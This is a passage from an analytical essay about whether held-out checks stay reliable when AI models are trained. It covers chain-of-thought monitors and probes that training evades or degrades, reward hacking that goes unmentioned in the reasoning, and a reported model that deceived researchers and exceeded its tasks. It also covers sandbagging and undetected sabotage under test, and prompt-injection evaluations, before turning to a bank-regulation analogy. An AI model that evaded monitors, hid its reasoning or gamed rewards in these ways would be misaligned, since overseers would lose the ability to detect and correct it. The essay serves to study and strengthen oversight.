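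d′ = (average score of exploits − average score of honest answers) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

The hypothetical checks below show why the difference matters. Each check flags answers that score above 0.6. Within each check, the scores for exploits and the scores for honest answers follow separate bell curves with the same spread.

| State of the check | Average score of exploits | Average score of honest answers | Standard deviation | d′ | Exploits flagged | Honest answers flagged |
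|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 4 | 98% | 2% |
| Evaded only | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 4 | 16% | almost none |
| Degraded only | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 1 | 98% | 84% |
| Evaded and degraded | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | almost none | almost none |

Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would repair the check in the second row, which would again flag 98 per cent of exploits and 2 per cent of honest answers. No threshold can repair the check in the last row. The check in the third row still catches nearly every exploit, but it also flags enough honest answers that an auditor would spend much of the time investigating them.

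In one of Aether's runs, the penalty came from the weaker monitor that was given both the reasoning and the output. The stronger monitor given the same inputs was not used in training, but its d′ fell from 3.75 to 1.25 and its AUROC from 0.996 to 0.810. If its scores followed bell curves, a threshold that flagged 5 per cent of honest answers would have caught about 98 per cent of exploits before training and 35 per cent afterwards. The stronger monitor given only outputs also got worse, and the weaker monitors and both probes could no longer tell exploits from honest answers at all.

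These checks failed in different ways. The weaker monitors were evaded and degraded, because their average score for exploits fell to zero. The stronger monitors still gave exploits high scores, but their scores for honest answers rose. The probes' average scores for exploits and honest answers converged at a high level. An auditor who watched only for a drop in alarms would have caught the failure of the weaker monitors but not the other failures.

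This was a single, striking run, and the average effects were less severe. Most checks degraded slightly even when the model trained without a penalty, so the researchers subtracted that loss from the other results. After this correction, training against the stronger monitor seemed to make most other checks better at telling exploits from honest answers. Training against a weaker monitor seemed to degrade the probes. Training against a probe degraded all the language-model monitors, possibly more than it degraded the other probe, though the uncertainty was large.

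The encouraging result for the stronger monitor is little evidence of what would happen under heavy pressure. The averages include only runs in which more than 10 per cent of answers were exploits at some point, and the stronger monitor was so hard to evade that exploits became common only when the penalty was very low. On the few occasions when the stronger monitor's suspicion score fell, the weaker monitors' scores fell at least as much, so a weaker monitor may be a poor backup for a stronger one. But these falls were often tiny, for example from 1.0 to 0.9, and the researchers had to extrapolate from them.

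Across the runs, changes in average suspicion tended to spread from one check to another more than losses of d′ did. If that pattern is real, a held-out check is more likely to be evaded than degraded, and setting a new threshold after training could make it useful again. The auditor would need correctly labelled examples from the trained policy to set that threshold, as with a new probe.

Checks that degraded usually did so gradually, so a developer who ran the held-out checks several times during training would be more likely to notice. But using the results to decide when to stop or restart training is a form of selection, and the checks would no longer be sealed.

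The study used one starting model, one environment and a few dozen training runs, and the researchers advise against trusting the exact size of any one effect. They also say they could not have predicted whether training on a monitor would help or harm a probe, or how training on a probe would affect a monitor. A developer is therefore guessing if they assume that two diagnostics are independent because one reads text and the other reads activations.

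### Restoring information that training has removed

Damage to the chain of thought is not always permanent. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained models to write reasoning that helps to predict what they do next. For each prompt, they sampled several pieces of reasoning, each followed by an output, and gave each pair a reward of

log(probability of the output given its own reasoning ÷ average probability of the output given each sampled piece of reasoning) ÷ length of the output

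If an output has a probability of 0.4 after its own reasoning and 0.1 on average, the ratio is 4 and the reward is positive. If the reasoning makes no difference to the output, the ratio is 1 and the reward is zero. The reward uses no monitor verdicts or labels for good or bad behaviour, so it does not steer the model towards any particular monitor's blind spots. A second term limits how much the outputs that follow a given piece of reasoning can change, which discourages the model from giving ordinary words private meanings.

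They tested the method on models whose reasoning had become less informative for three different reasons.

| What had damaged the reasoning | Measure | Damaged model | After the new training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for short reasoning | A language model's rating of the reasoning, from 0 to 4 | 3.48 (originally 3.79) | about 3.66 |
| Penalties from a monitor | Share of exploits that a monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% |
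| Training documents that described a monitor and what would happen if it detected concealment | Share of deceptive answers that a monitor caught | 39.5% | 93.1% |

In the first row, the method recovered 56 per cent of the loss on a set of difficult science questions and kept 80 per cent of the savings in length. On two other sets it recovered 42 and 24 per cent. The abstract says the three damaged models recovered "most or all" of what they had lost, which is generous given these figures and the 37.4 per cent in the second row.

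The improvement in the second row was still large. The damaged model exploited the tests in 86.3 per cent of its answers, and the monitor missed about 850 exploits per 1,000 answers. After training, the model exploited the tests in 26.6 per cent of its answers, and the monitor missed about 170 exploits per 1,000 answers. False alarms on honest answers rose only from 2.9 to 3.9 per cent. Rewarding the model just for writing more produced reasoning of about the same length, but the monitor caught only 3.9 per cent of exploits.

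Missed exploits fell mostly because the model exploited the tests less, not because the monitor caught more of the remaining exploits. The share of answers that genuinely solved the problem rose from 11.2 to 48.6 per cent. This is good for the developer but complicates an audit. If the developer repairs the reasoning before the audit, the auditor examines a policy that behaves differently and learns little about how the damaged one behaved.

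Without the term that limits changes in outputs, the monitor caught more exploits (54.5 per cent) but wrongly flagged 20.1 per cent of honest answers, and the model genuinely solved only 20.7 per cent of the problems. An auditor who looked only at the share of exploits caught would have chosen the worse version.

The method also helped models whose reasoning had not been damaged. After training, a probe better predicted whether the model's responses to three collections of harmful requests would be safe. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe responses, rose from 71.4 to 80.2 per cent on one collection, from 74.1 to 77.1 on another and from 68.5 to 73.6 on the third. The training did not use the probe, so spillover improved a held-out check in this case.

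Anwar and colleagues leave open whether the gains would survive further training, or attempts to evade a monitor that are adapted to the new method. Their experiments show that some of the damage can be reversed under known conditions. Developers would still need to know that damage had occurred, unless they used the method routinely.

### The dispute over training on diagnostics

Some AI safety researchers think developers should reserve certain diagnostics for auditing and never train on them. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." On this view, training on a diagnostic favours better thoughts but also bad thoughts that are harder to detect. In 2025 Zvi Mowshowitz called such training "the most forbidden technique" and argued that developers should train only on a model's final output, never on the method that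 produced it or on the tools used to analyse that method.

Daniel Kokotajlo takes a less absolute position in a comment on *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*. He accepts that good behaviour in training is only a proxy for good behaviour when the stakes are high, so he sees no strong principled reason to train on behaviour but not on reasoning. He insists, however, that developers keep at least one test and never train on it or anything remotely similar. He considers the chain of thought the best candidate for that test.

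Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the study by Wong and colleagues, argues that all training uses some proxy for desired behaviour. He sees no fundamental reason to allow training on a model's outputs but forbid training on its internals, and thinks experiments should settle the matter. He is more worried about refitting a probe repeatedly during training than about training against one fixed probe, because a developer who trains against a fixed probe can probably fit a new one at the end.

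The essay tentatively recommends using some diagnostics in training, and perhaps many, if they are strong and differ enough that one is likely to catch an exploit that another misses. It adds that keeping some for evaluation is still valuable. As evidence, it cites an experiment on lie detectors by the research organisation FAR. Models trained by reinforcement learning lied more than 85 per cent of the time when the detector caught fewer than about 70 per cent of lies. The rate was below 25 per cent when the detector caught more than about 80 per cent, when KL regularisation was strong, or when the researchers used a different training method.

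Part of this dispute is about what happens to a check when developers train on it. Yudkowsky's warning describes the result in Baker and colleagues' experiment well, and it also fits most of the runs in which Wong and colleagues penalised a model using a real monitor or probe. That result is not inevitable, since Taufeeque and colleagues obtained honest policies. But the researchers in these studies knew which answers were exploits, so they could tell an honest policy from one that merely passed the check. A developer without that knowledge would need another check that had been kept out of training.

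The essay describes a framework by Kaufmann and colleagues that may help predict the outcome. They ask whether a reward for the reasoning and a reward for the output favour the same behaviour, are unrelated, or conflict. In their experiments, conflicting rewards made reasoning less informative and were hard for models to satisfy. Baker and colleagues' rewards conflicted because models were rewarded for passing the tests by cheating, but not for reasoning openly about it. A reward for writing clearly might not conflict with any other reward, yet a rule against all training on reasoning would forbid it too.

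Mowshowitz's rule has a separate weakness, because Drori and colleagues followed it and still lost information from the reasoning. Kokotajlo's condition that developers avoid training on anything similar is stricter, but Aether's results make it hard to apply. Penalizing a model with a probe weakened monitors that read text, and few people would have called the probe and those monitors similar. Keeping a diagnostic out of training is therefore a reasonable precaution, but it does not show that the diagnostic still works.

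Nanda's expectation about fixed probes has more support. When the original probe failed, Fel and colleagues could usually restore detection by fitting a new one. They did not settle Nanda's concern about repeatedly refitting probes during training, which trains the model against every probe a developer might fit later.

The essay makes claims about both the strength and the diversity of diagnostics. Aether's stronger monitor was very hard to evade, and FAR's better detectors led to more honesty, so strength does seem to help. But it is hard to tell which checks are strong, because Wong and colleagues found that accuracy before training was a poor guide. There is much less evidence about diversity, because Aether, Baker and colleagues, and Taufeeque and colleagues each penalised a model using one diagnostic at a time. The essay does cite an Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained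 a model to insert hidden flaws into code while avoiding a monitor of its output, a monitor of its reasoning, or both. With both in place, reasoning no longer helped the model insert more flaws without alerting the reasoning monitor. That is encouraging, but the experiment covered only one pair of monitors and one kind of task.

Steven Byrnes, who quotes Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, shares their concern but sees a possible exception. He argues that the human brain corrects its beliefs using prediction errors and uses rewards based on those beliefs only to adjust its desires, so the rewards don't distort the beliefs they depend on. An AI system built this way might learn from a diagnostic without damaging what the diagnostic reads. Drori and colleagues' separation of reasoning from output is similar, but none of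 these studies separated a model's beliefs from its desires.

Bronson Schoen, another participant in the debate, expects developers to adopt any useful technique until someone proves that it conceals misbehaviour. He thinks developers should instead have to show that a held-out detector still works. Aether's researchers likewise recommend that anyone who relies on a held-out check should first have evidence, or a theoretical reason to believe, that the training will not degrade it.

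## The record of AI developers: whether held-out checks stay held out

Developers cannot show that a held-out detector still works unless they know it was held out. In the laboratory, researchers choose exactly which signals reach the reward. But a company training a commercial model combines many tasks, each with its own scoring code, and a mistake in any of that code can bring a check into training.

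### Anthropic's accidental exposures

Anthropic has disclosed several such mistakes in its risk reports and system cards (documents that developers publish about a model's abilities and safety tests). Redwood Research collected and criticised them. In the largest, the reward function received Claude Mythos Preview's chain of thought in about 8 per cent of its training episodes, although Anthropic had meant to keep the chain of thought out of training. The same technical error affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time.

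Opus 4.6 also had a separate, much smaller fault that exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01 per cent of samples, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic noticed this one and described it in the model's system card. Redwood Research argues that the company should have reworked its process then, which might have protected Mythos Preview. An older model, Claude Opus 4, also had its reasoning exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear whether it wanted to avoid this.

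These percentages count every episode in which the reward function received the reasoning, whether or not the reasoning changed the reward. Reasoning wouldn't affect the reward from a function that only runs a program's tests, but it might well affect the reward from a language model that grades the whole transcript. The direct pressure on Mythos Preview's reasoning could therefore have been anything from negligible to substantial.

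Redwood Research worries more about the process than about these particular models. Other checks can leak into training in the same way. For example, if developers generate test scenarios and training tasks by the same method, a model may learn to recognise the tests. Redwood Research also accepts that Anthropic's safety case for its models relied little on their reasoning, so protecting that reasoning was not a top priority. It does not treat the accidents as typical of Anthropic's safety work, and thinks the company takes more care over the checks on which its safety case depends.

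That caveat limits the harm from these accidents, but safety arguments can be reused for later models. Anthropic (2025) wrote its pilot risk report on Opus 4 so that the analysis could also apply to later models with similar capabilities and risks, and concluded that it covered Opus 4.1. Reusing an analysis carries forward any mistaken belief about what information could affect the reward.

### Two tests of separation

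Redwood Research suggests two ways to find such faults. The first is to read 100 random examples of exactly what the reward function receives and look for reasoning that should not be there. If a share s of the samples is exposed, the chance that n random samples miss the fault is

(1 − s)ⁿ

| Share of samples exposed | Chance that 100 samples miss the fault | Samples needed for a 95% chance of finding it |
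|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.02% | 36 |
| 1% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.01% | 99% | about 30,000 |

With 8 per cent of samples exposed, the chance of missing the fault is 0.0002, so an afternoon's reading would almost certainly have found the error that reached Mythos Preview. Even a reader who overlooked half of the exposed samples would miss the fault less than 2 per cent of the time.

The same test would almost certainly have missed the smaller fault in Opus 4.6. Redwood Research suggests reading more samples from the most influential parts of training, such as the end. If 0.01 per cent of all samples were exposed and all of them came from the last 1 per cent of training, the rate in that stretch would be 1 per cent, and about 300 samples from it would be enough, instead of 30,000 from the whole run.

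Sampling by task can save even more work. If a fault lies in the code for one kind of task and affects every episode of that kind, reading one episode of each kind will find it, however rare the task is. A comment on the Redwood Research essay quotes a statement that one error was confined to computer use through a graphical interface, office work and a small set of science and technology tasks. Sampling every kind of task is well suited to finding faults that cluster like this.

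Redwood Research points out that the test works only if someone has told the reader that the reasoning should be absent, and it suspects that poor communication may have been part of the problem at Anthropic. A developer may also lack representative samples before the first full training run. Even so, Redwood Research estimates that finding the larger error in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 would have taken a few hours, and that a fairly reliable process for catching faulty tasks before training would have taken one person a couple of weeks. It calls its account of what happened inside the company speculation.

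The second test needs no reading, so software can run it on many more episodes.

1. Pick finished episodes at random.
2. Change the reasoning in each one and leave the actions and the output exactly as they were.
3. Calculate the reward again and see whether it has changed.

Some reward functions give slightly different scores each time, especially when a language model does the grading. The auditor then has to score the original several times as well, to measure how much the reward varies when nothing has changed. If the standard deviation of those scores is twice the effect of the change, about 85 scores for each version give a 90 per cent chance of detecting the effect at the 5 per cent significance level.

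The change also has to be one that would affect the reward if the reasoning were graded. Replacing one harmless sentence with another might not change the reward even if a grader had read all of the reasoning. Inserting "I will edit the tests so that they pass" would be more revealing. The two tests complement each other because reading the samples shows whether the reward function receives the reasoning, and altering the reasoning shows whether it affects the reward.

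Both checks are simple, and a policy cannot pass them by behaving differently, because they examine the training code. That protection weakens if AI agents write the code. Redwood Research expects developers to hand much of this work to AI agents, and warns that the agents may overlook such faults or even try to undermine safety measures.

Neither test can detect spillover. Drori and colleagues penalised only the final output, so their reward function would have passed both tests as properly separated from the reasoning, but the reasoning still lost information.

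### How much exposure changes a model

A developer can discover that a check has leaked into training without knowing how much damage the leak did. Google has published a rare estimate of such damage. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main figures. The run was small and did not contribute to any model Google released.

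During training, terms related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features that indicate hacking became 26 per cent more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

The three figures are easier to compare as counts. Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and the number rose in proportion to the suspicious features.

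| | Start of training | End of training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 1,000 | 1,260 | +26% |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 | −10% |
| Not mentioned | 112 | 459 | about four times as many |

A developer who counted suspicious words would have concluded that shortcuts had fallen by more than half, when they had probably become more common. The reasoning itself remained much more informative than the word count, because most shortcuts still left some trace in it. A monitor that read it carefully could have caught up to 64 per cent of shortcuts at the end, down from 89 per cent at the start.

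In a comparable Google run, where the reward was calculated without access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is evidence that the penalty caused the decline. One small run and one comparison are not enough to estimate how large the effect would be in a commercial model, where reasoning might be exposed to the reward in 8 per cent of episodes or in 0.01 per cent. Dragan and Popa cite this case as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

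Redwood Research has no matching comparison for Anthropic's models. In an appendix to the essay, one of its researchers guesses that Anthropic's models reveal considerably less of their thinking than OpenAI's do, but doesn't think the accidents are the main reason. Anthropic's models sometimes do part of their thinking in the output, which training rewards and penalises as usual, and this may also affect how they write their reasoning. The researcher also thinks the examples used to start off the training may have included unexplained leaps. If developers use an exposed model's reasoning as examples to train a new model, the new model could inherit the habit without any exposure of its own.

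If the error was confined to a few kinds of task, Anthropic could estimate its effect by training one model with the error and one without it, then comparing how informative their reasoning was on those tasks and on others. A larger decline on the exposed tasks would suggest that the error mattered. The comparison would probably understate the damage, since a model that learns to write less in office work may also write less elsewhere.

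OpenAI's experience suggests that keeping a check out of training is not enough either. Redwood Research praises the company for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of the reward. But the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model's reasoning is less useful to monitors than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform, and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks, without being detected. OpenAI found no sign that it was hiding messages in innocent-looking text.

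These results do not show whether the decline came from spillover, greater general ability or something else in training. They come mostly from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to hide, so they measure its ability to hide more than its tendency to do so. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit alignment beyond reading the model's reasoning.

A developer can detect a decline of this kind only by measuring both models the same way. Cheng notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had stronger control over its reasoning than any current model, but nobody knew this when the model came out because CoTControl, the benchmark that measures such control, did not yet exist.

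### Which tests OpenAI held back

OpenAI describes how several of its alignment tests relate to the training of GPT-6 Astra. It added much of this explanation on 9 September 2026, six days after it first published the system card. The figures below are rates of unwanted behaviour. Those for the first three tests were measured at the models' highest reasoning setting.

| Test | Relation to training | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
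|---|---|---|---|
| A second model has blocked an action; does the model try to get round the block? | Built after training | 5% | 0% |
| The software has refused access or given a warning; does the model look for another way? | Built after training | 64% | 19% |
| A hacking exercise contains a forbidden shortcut; does the model attack it? | No training tasks built to match it, but training penalised cheating elsewhere | 55.4% | 0% |
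| Office and browser tasks contain opportunities for harmful mistakes; does the model make them? | Training taught care with important actions | 18.8% | 3.4% |

The first two tests provide the best evidence because they were built after GPT-6 Astra was trained, so they could not have entered its training by accident. This precaution is simple, and anyone with dated records can verify it. The 19 per cent result on the second test is also useful because it leaves room to measure improvement in later models. But the precaution protects a test for only one model. Once developers have seen the 19 per cent result, they can work on the problem before they train the next model, and the test is then no longer held out.

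The third test is harder to interpret. It uses the most difficult problems in ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must break into a computer system and find a hidden string of text called a flag. OpenAI put a second flag in the surrounding test equipment, which a well-behaved model should leave alone. OpenAI designed the test in response to a recent security incident that centred on similar problems and involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

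OpenAI says it did not build training tasks to target this test or reproduce the incident, but its training did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions when they arose elsewhere. The test is meant to show whether the effect of that training carries over. GPT-6 Astra made no attack on the second flag and solved the assigned problem legitimately 1.3 per cent of the time. The result is encouraging, but it covers only two planted services in one unusual setting. The model may also have recognised the bait, and OpenAI treats awareness of being tested as a limit on its alignment results.

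A measured rate of zero is also weaker evidence when there were fewer attempts. If a model does nothing wrong in 300 independent attempts, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, it would misbehave about 100 times in 10,000 similar opportunities.

### Tests that share a source with training

A test can contain new cases and still closely resemble training. OpenAI trains its models to resist prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or document try to divert an agent from the user's request. It uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red to generate both its training attacks and its internal evaluations. The defence's average success rate on these evaluations rose from 96.23 to 99.79 per cent, so successful attacks became about 18 times rarer.

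The security company Gray Swan tested the same ability with 1,810 attacks of its own. OpenAI reports that the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts fell from 27.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, about a third of the earlier figure. The two tests count success differently, but if each of 15 attempts succeeded independently at the internal rates, the chance of at least one success would have fallen from about 44 to 3 per cent, about a fourteenth of the earlier figure.

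The improvement therefore looks much larger on the test that uses the same attacker as training. Differences in the attacks may explain part of this gap, and attempts on one scenario are unlikely to be independent. GPT-6 Astra is still more resistant on both tests, so the outside test mainly corrects the estimated size of the gain.

OpenAI kept some attackers out of its training data on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model give harmful help. Half the prompts in its fixed tests came from an attacker that had produced no training data. Another test used attackers that adapted over several turns and, according to OpenAI, were quite different from the ones in training. Holding back an attacker is a stronger precaution than holding back some of its prompts, because a model can learn to recognise patterns in one attacker's prompts.

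The way testers choose prompts also biases results, even when they hold back an attacker. OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests contain prompts designed to defeat its earlier models. Suppose an old model and a new one each resist 90 per cent of all attacks, and their failures are unrelated. If testers keep only the attacks that defeated the old model, the old model will score zero and the new one will score 90 per cent, although neither is safer.

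OpenAI warns that the older models' scores on these prompts do not represent their performance in ordinary use. The same caution applies to its tests of factual accuracy, which use conversations where users of earlier models reported mistakes. An auditor comparing two models should choose cases without regard to either model's failures, or include an equal number of failures from each.

Outside testers reduce the risk of overlap between test cases and training data if they keep their cases private. Google includes independent external testing in its assessments of the risks from weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. But if the testers return every failed case to the developer, those cases can become training material for the next version.

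Held-out tests can also help a developer judge its other tests. OpenAI found that gains on HealthBench Professional, a public test of answers to clinicians' questions, predicted gains on its held-out tests much better than older versions of HealthBench did. OpenAI now recommends the Professional version for tracking the best models.

### When a check's own sensitivity changes

OpenAI also simulated how GPT-6 Astra would behave on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff. The model received about 53 per cent fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol on matched tasks. This test uses realistic work rather than invented dilemmas, so it should be harder for the model to recognise as a test.

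The flags, however, came from a judge that read the models' reasoning, and GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information. The number of flags depends on both the amount of misbehaviour and the share that the judge can detect:

flags = misbehaviour × share detected

If the judge detected 90 per cent of serious misbehaviour by both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, such misbehaviour fell by 53 per cent from Sol to Astra. If it detected 90 per cent of Sol's but only 60 per cent of Astra's, the fall was about 30 per cent. If it detected only about 42 per cent of Astra's, there was no improvement.

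Nothing suggests that detection fell that far in ordinary work, and the tests in the table above count actions, which do not depend on what a model discloses. But the comparison assumes that the check worked equally well on both models, and OpenAI's other findings suggest that detection declined. A better method would be to judge a sample of tasks from the actions alone, by checking which files and permissions each model used, and see whether the difference between the models stayed the same. Planting known misbehaviour in transcripts from both models would not fully solve the problem, because planted reasoning may be more explicit than the model's own.

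### A failed test and a later release

OpenAI also uses alignment tests for selection. It introduced tests that a version of GPT-6 Astra had to pass before staff could use it, and then restricted the model's use inside the company for a period.

OpenAI soon rejected a model on these grounds. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, for safety reasons. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that, in internal tests, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had planned to release it in October and expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help.

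The decision shows that OpenAI's tests could stop a release that the company wanted. That makes a later pass somewhat more credible than a pass on a test that no model has ever failed. GPT-6 Astra had done well on many alignment tests only weeks earlier, so the decision also shows why each version needs its own audit.

In November, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported, OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra. The September reports explain why the company stopped the earlier model, but they cannot show what it changed afterwards. In that short time, OpenAI could have switched to a different candidate already in development, corrected its training method, or trained the rejected model further. By MacDermott's arithmetic, a pass is good evidence if OpenAI trained a new candidate without weakening the test, but much weaker evidence if it adjusted the old one until it passed.

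An outside auditor could tell these cases apart if OpenAI's records showed how many versions failed between the two models, whether GPT-6.2 Astra faced the same tests as GPT-6.1 Astra, and whether any cases from the failed tests, or new cases generated in the same way, were used in training. The auditor could then give both models a new test, built after GPT-6.2 Astra's training ended. If GPT-6.2 Astra did much better than the shelved model on the old tests but no better on the new one, OpenAI would have reason to suspect that it had improved the model's test results more than its behaviour.

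## The record of regulated industries: bank capital and vehicle emissions

Bank supervisors and vehicle regulators have spent decades checking large firms that have expert staff and a lot of money at stake, while AI developers and their auditors have had only a few years to learn from each other. Regulators in both industries have tried simple checks and more complex ones, and researchers have measured how the firms responded.

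### Two ways to measure a bank's capital

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that belongs to its owners. It absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to, so supervisors set a minimum. Banks often prefer to hold less, because capital is an expensive way to fund loans. Supervisors use two measures:

leverage ratio = capital ÷ total assets

risk-weighted ratio = capital ÷ sum of (each asset × its risk weight)

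The leverage ratio is a simple check that anyone can recompute from a balance sheet. The risk-weighted ratio accounts for some assets being safer than others. Suppose a bank has €4 of capital and €100 of assets, half in government bonds with a risk weight of zero and half in company loans with a risk weight of 100 per cent.

| What the bank does | Leverage ratio | Risk-weighted ratio |
|---|---|---|
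| Nothing | 4% | 8% |
| Swaps its bonds for more company loans | 4% | 4% |
| Keeps its assets, but halves the loans' risk weight | 4% | 16% |
| Swaps its bonds and halves the risk weight | 4% | 8% |

When a bank moves into riskier assets, its risk-weighted capital ratio falls but its leverage ratio does not change. The risk-weighted ratio doubles, however, if the bank can persuade its supervisor that the same loans are half as risky. A bank that does both can therefore leave both ratios unchanged.

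The last two rows are possible only if the bank has some influence over the weights. Under Basel I, the international agreement of 1988, it had little. *The dog and the frisbee* (Haldane and Madouros, 2012) describes a 30-page document with five weights, which a bank could apply with pen and paper. But loans with very different risks had the same weight, so banks had a reason to choose the riskier ones, which paid more interest. Basel II, agreed in 2004, addressed this by letting banks estimate risks with their own models, subject to a supervisor's approval. It was 347 pages long, and the number of calculations for a large bank rose from fewer than ten under Basel I to several million.

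### What banks predicted and what happened

Germany's introduction of Basel II in 2007 gave researchers something close to an experiment. Behn, Haselmann and Vig studied it in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2021), using the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million. Of the 1,603 banks in their sample, 45 mostly large ones adopted the model-based approach. Supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years a bank that adopted it had some loans whose capital requirement depended on the bank's own estimates and others with a fixed risk weight. The bank estimated each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year for both kinds of loan.

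| Loans from the 45 banks, 2008 to 2012 | Bank's estimate affected its capital requirement | Bank's estimate did not affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly loan records | 237,985 | 59,000 |
| Average predicted chance of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Share that defaulted | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

Banks slightly overestimated defaults when the estimate had no effect on their capital. When the estimate did affect their capital, they underestimated defaults by about 0.8 percentage points on average. They underestimated defaults in every year of the study, which included a downturn and a recovery.

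Because the two groups of loans might have differed in other ways, Behn and colleagues also compared estimates for the same company in the same year. The estimates were 22 to 29 per cent lower when they affected the bank's capital. If the median estimate of 0.38 per cent was 22 per cent too low, the bank held €5.19 of capital for each €100 of unsecured lending when it should have held €5.85.

The errors were largest where they saved the most capital. Under the Basel formula, a small cut in the estimated default rate reduces the capital requirement most for the safest borrowers. For the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, banks predicted that 0.06 per cent would default, and 0.53 per cent did. For the quarter with the highest estimates, defaults were only 1.2 times the prediction. Banks with less spare capital also gave lower estimates for the same company than other banks did. Behn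 and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates would have raised the requirement for the unsecured part of these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76 per cent.

The banks' estimates for existing borrowers hardly changed when the loans moved to the new system, and supervisors would probably have noticed if banks had simply lowered them. The problem was greater in new lending, where banks underestimated defaults by 0.8 to 1 percentage point more on loans made in the year after the reform than on loans made in the year before. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks may have left unfavourable judgements, for instance about a company's managers, out of the information they fed into approved models.

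A more innocent explanation is that companies may borrow from whichever bank has the most optimistic model, so a bank will tend to win the loans whose risk it has underestimated. Behn and colleagues accept that this may have contributed, but point out that banks charged higher interest on the loans they reported as safer, which suggests that the banks knew about the risk. The researchers do not accuse the banks of fraud. Supervisors did not see the interest rates, and the researchers had to work them out from repayments for a small part of the sample.

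The richer check did contain useful information. The models that set capital requirements were slightly better than the others at telling which borrowers would default, even though they underestimated the risk of default. They resembled the monitors in Aether's experiments that training had evaded but not degraded. However, applying the same correction to every prediction would not have fixed the bank models, because the error was much larger for the safest borrowers.

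In this case, complexity increased gameability. Each extra estimate was another figure that the bank could adjust and the supervisor had to verify, and supervisors had hundreds of models to examine. Some banks used an advanced version of the approach, in which they also estimated how much they would lose after a default. Their loans had lower risk weights but higher losses than loans under the basic version, although the pattern was not statistically significant in the strictest comparisons.

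Complexity was one cause, and another was that the banks supplied the estimates themselves. A complicated formula might do better if it used only figures that banks could not influence. Behn and colleagues doubt that models written by supervisors would solve the problem, because banks would change their lending to suit the models.

### Which ratio predicted failure

A check that is hard to game can still be uninformative, so it also matters how well each ratio identified weak banks. Haldane and Madouros examined about 100 banks with more than $100 billion each in assets at the end of 2006, of which 37 failed or needed government intervention in the financial crisis. The leverage ratios of those 37 had been 1.2 percentage points lower on average than the survivors', a statistically significant difference. The two groups' risk-weighted ratios had not differed significantly.

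These were preliminary results, but Aikman et al. also report that simple indicators such as leverage often predicted the failure of large banks better than more complex ones.

The ranking reversed among 8,500 mostly small US banks, 442 of which failed, where the risk-weighted ratio was a significant predictor of failure and the leverage ratio was not. In *Predicting bank failures*, Yang studied 417 failures and found a partial reversal. The leverage ratio was the better predictor for large banks, while both ratios were important for smaller ones.

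Haldane and Madouros offer two explanations. Risk weights may work better for small banks because their business is easier to model. Alternatively, US banks already had to meet a minimum leverage ratio, which may have encouraged them to buy riskier assets and made the ratio less informative. If the second explanation is right, the leverage ratio succeeded elsewhere partly because there was no international minimum before the crisis, so many of the large banks had less reason to manage it.

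A complex measure can also fail when nobody is gaming it, because it can fit chance patterns in the data. Haldane and Madouros predicted failures among small US banks using a model with several indicators of capital, asset quality, management, earnings and liquidity. When they fitted the model to 100 banks, it predicted failures at other banks less accurately than assuming that every bank had the same chance of failing. When they fitted it to 1,000 banks, it beat that assumption, but a single measure of liquidity still did better than the model.

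### How banks responded to a leverage limit

The main objection to the leverage ratio, given in the second row of the table above, is that if every asset needs the same capital, a bank earns more on its capital by holding riskier assets. US regulators introduced a leverage limit in 1981 and, partly for this reason, began moving to risk weights later in the decade. They added a new leverage limit for the largest banks after the crisis.

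*Bank Leverage Limits and Regulatory Arbitrage* (Choi, Holcomb and Morgan, 2018) compared the 15 banks subject to the new leverage limit with the 18 next largest. The covered banks bought riskier securities, which raised the average yield on their securities by about 0.4 percentage points relative to the other banks. The shift began in 2014, when regulators settled the details of the rule, more than three years before it took effect. The researchers found no similar shift in loans.

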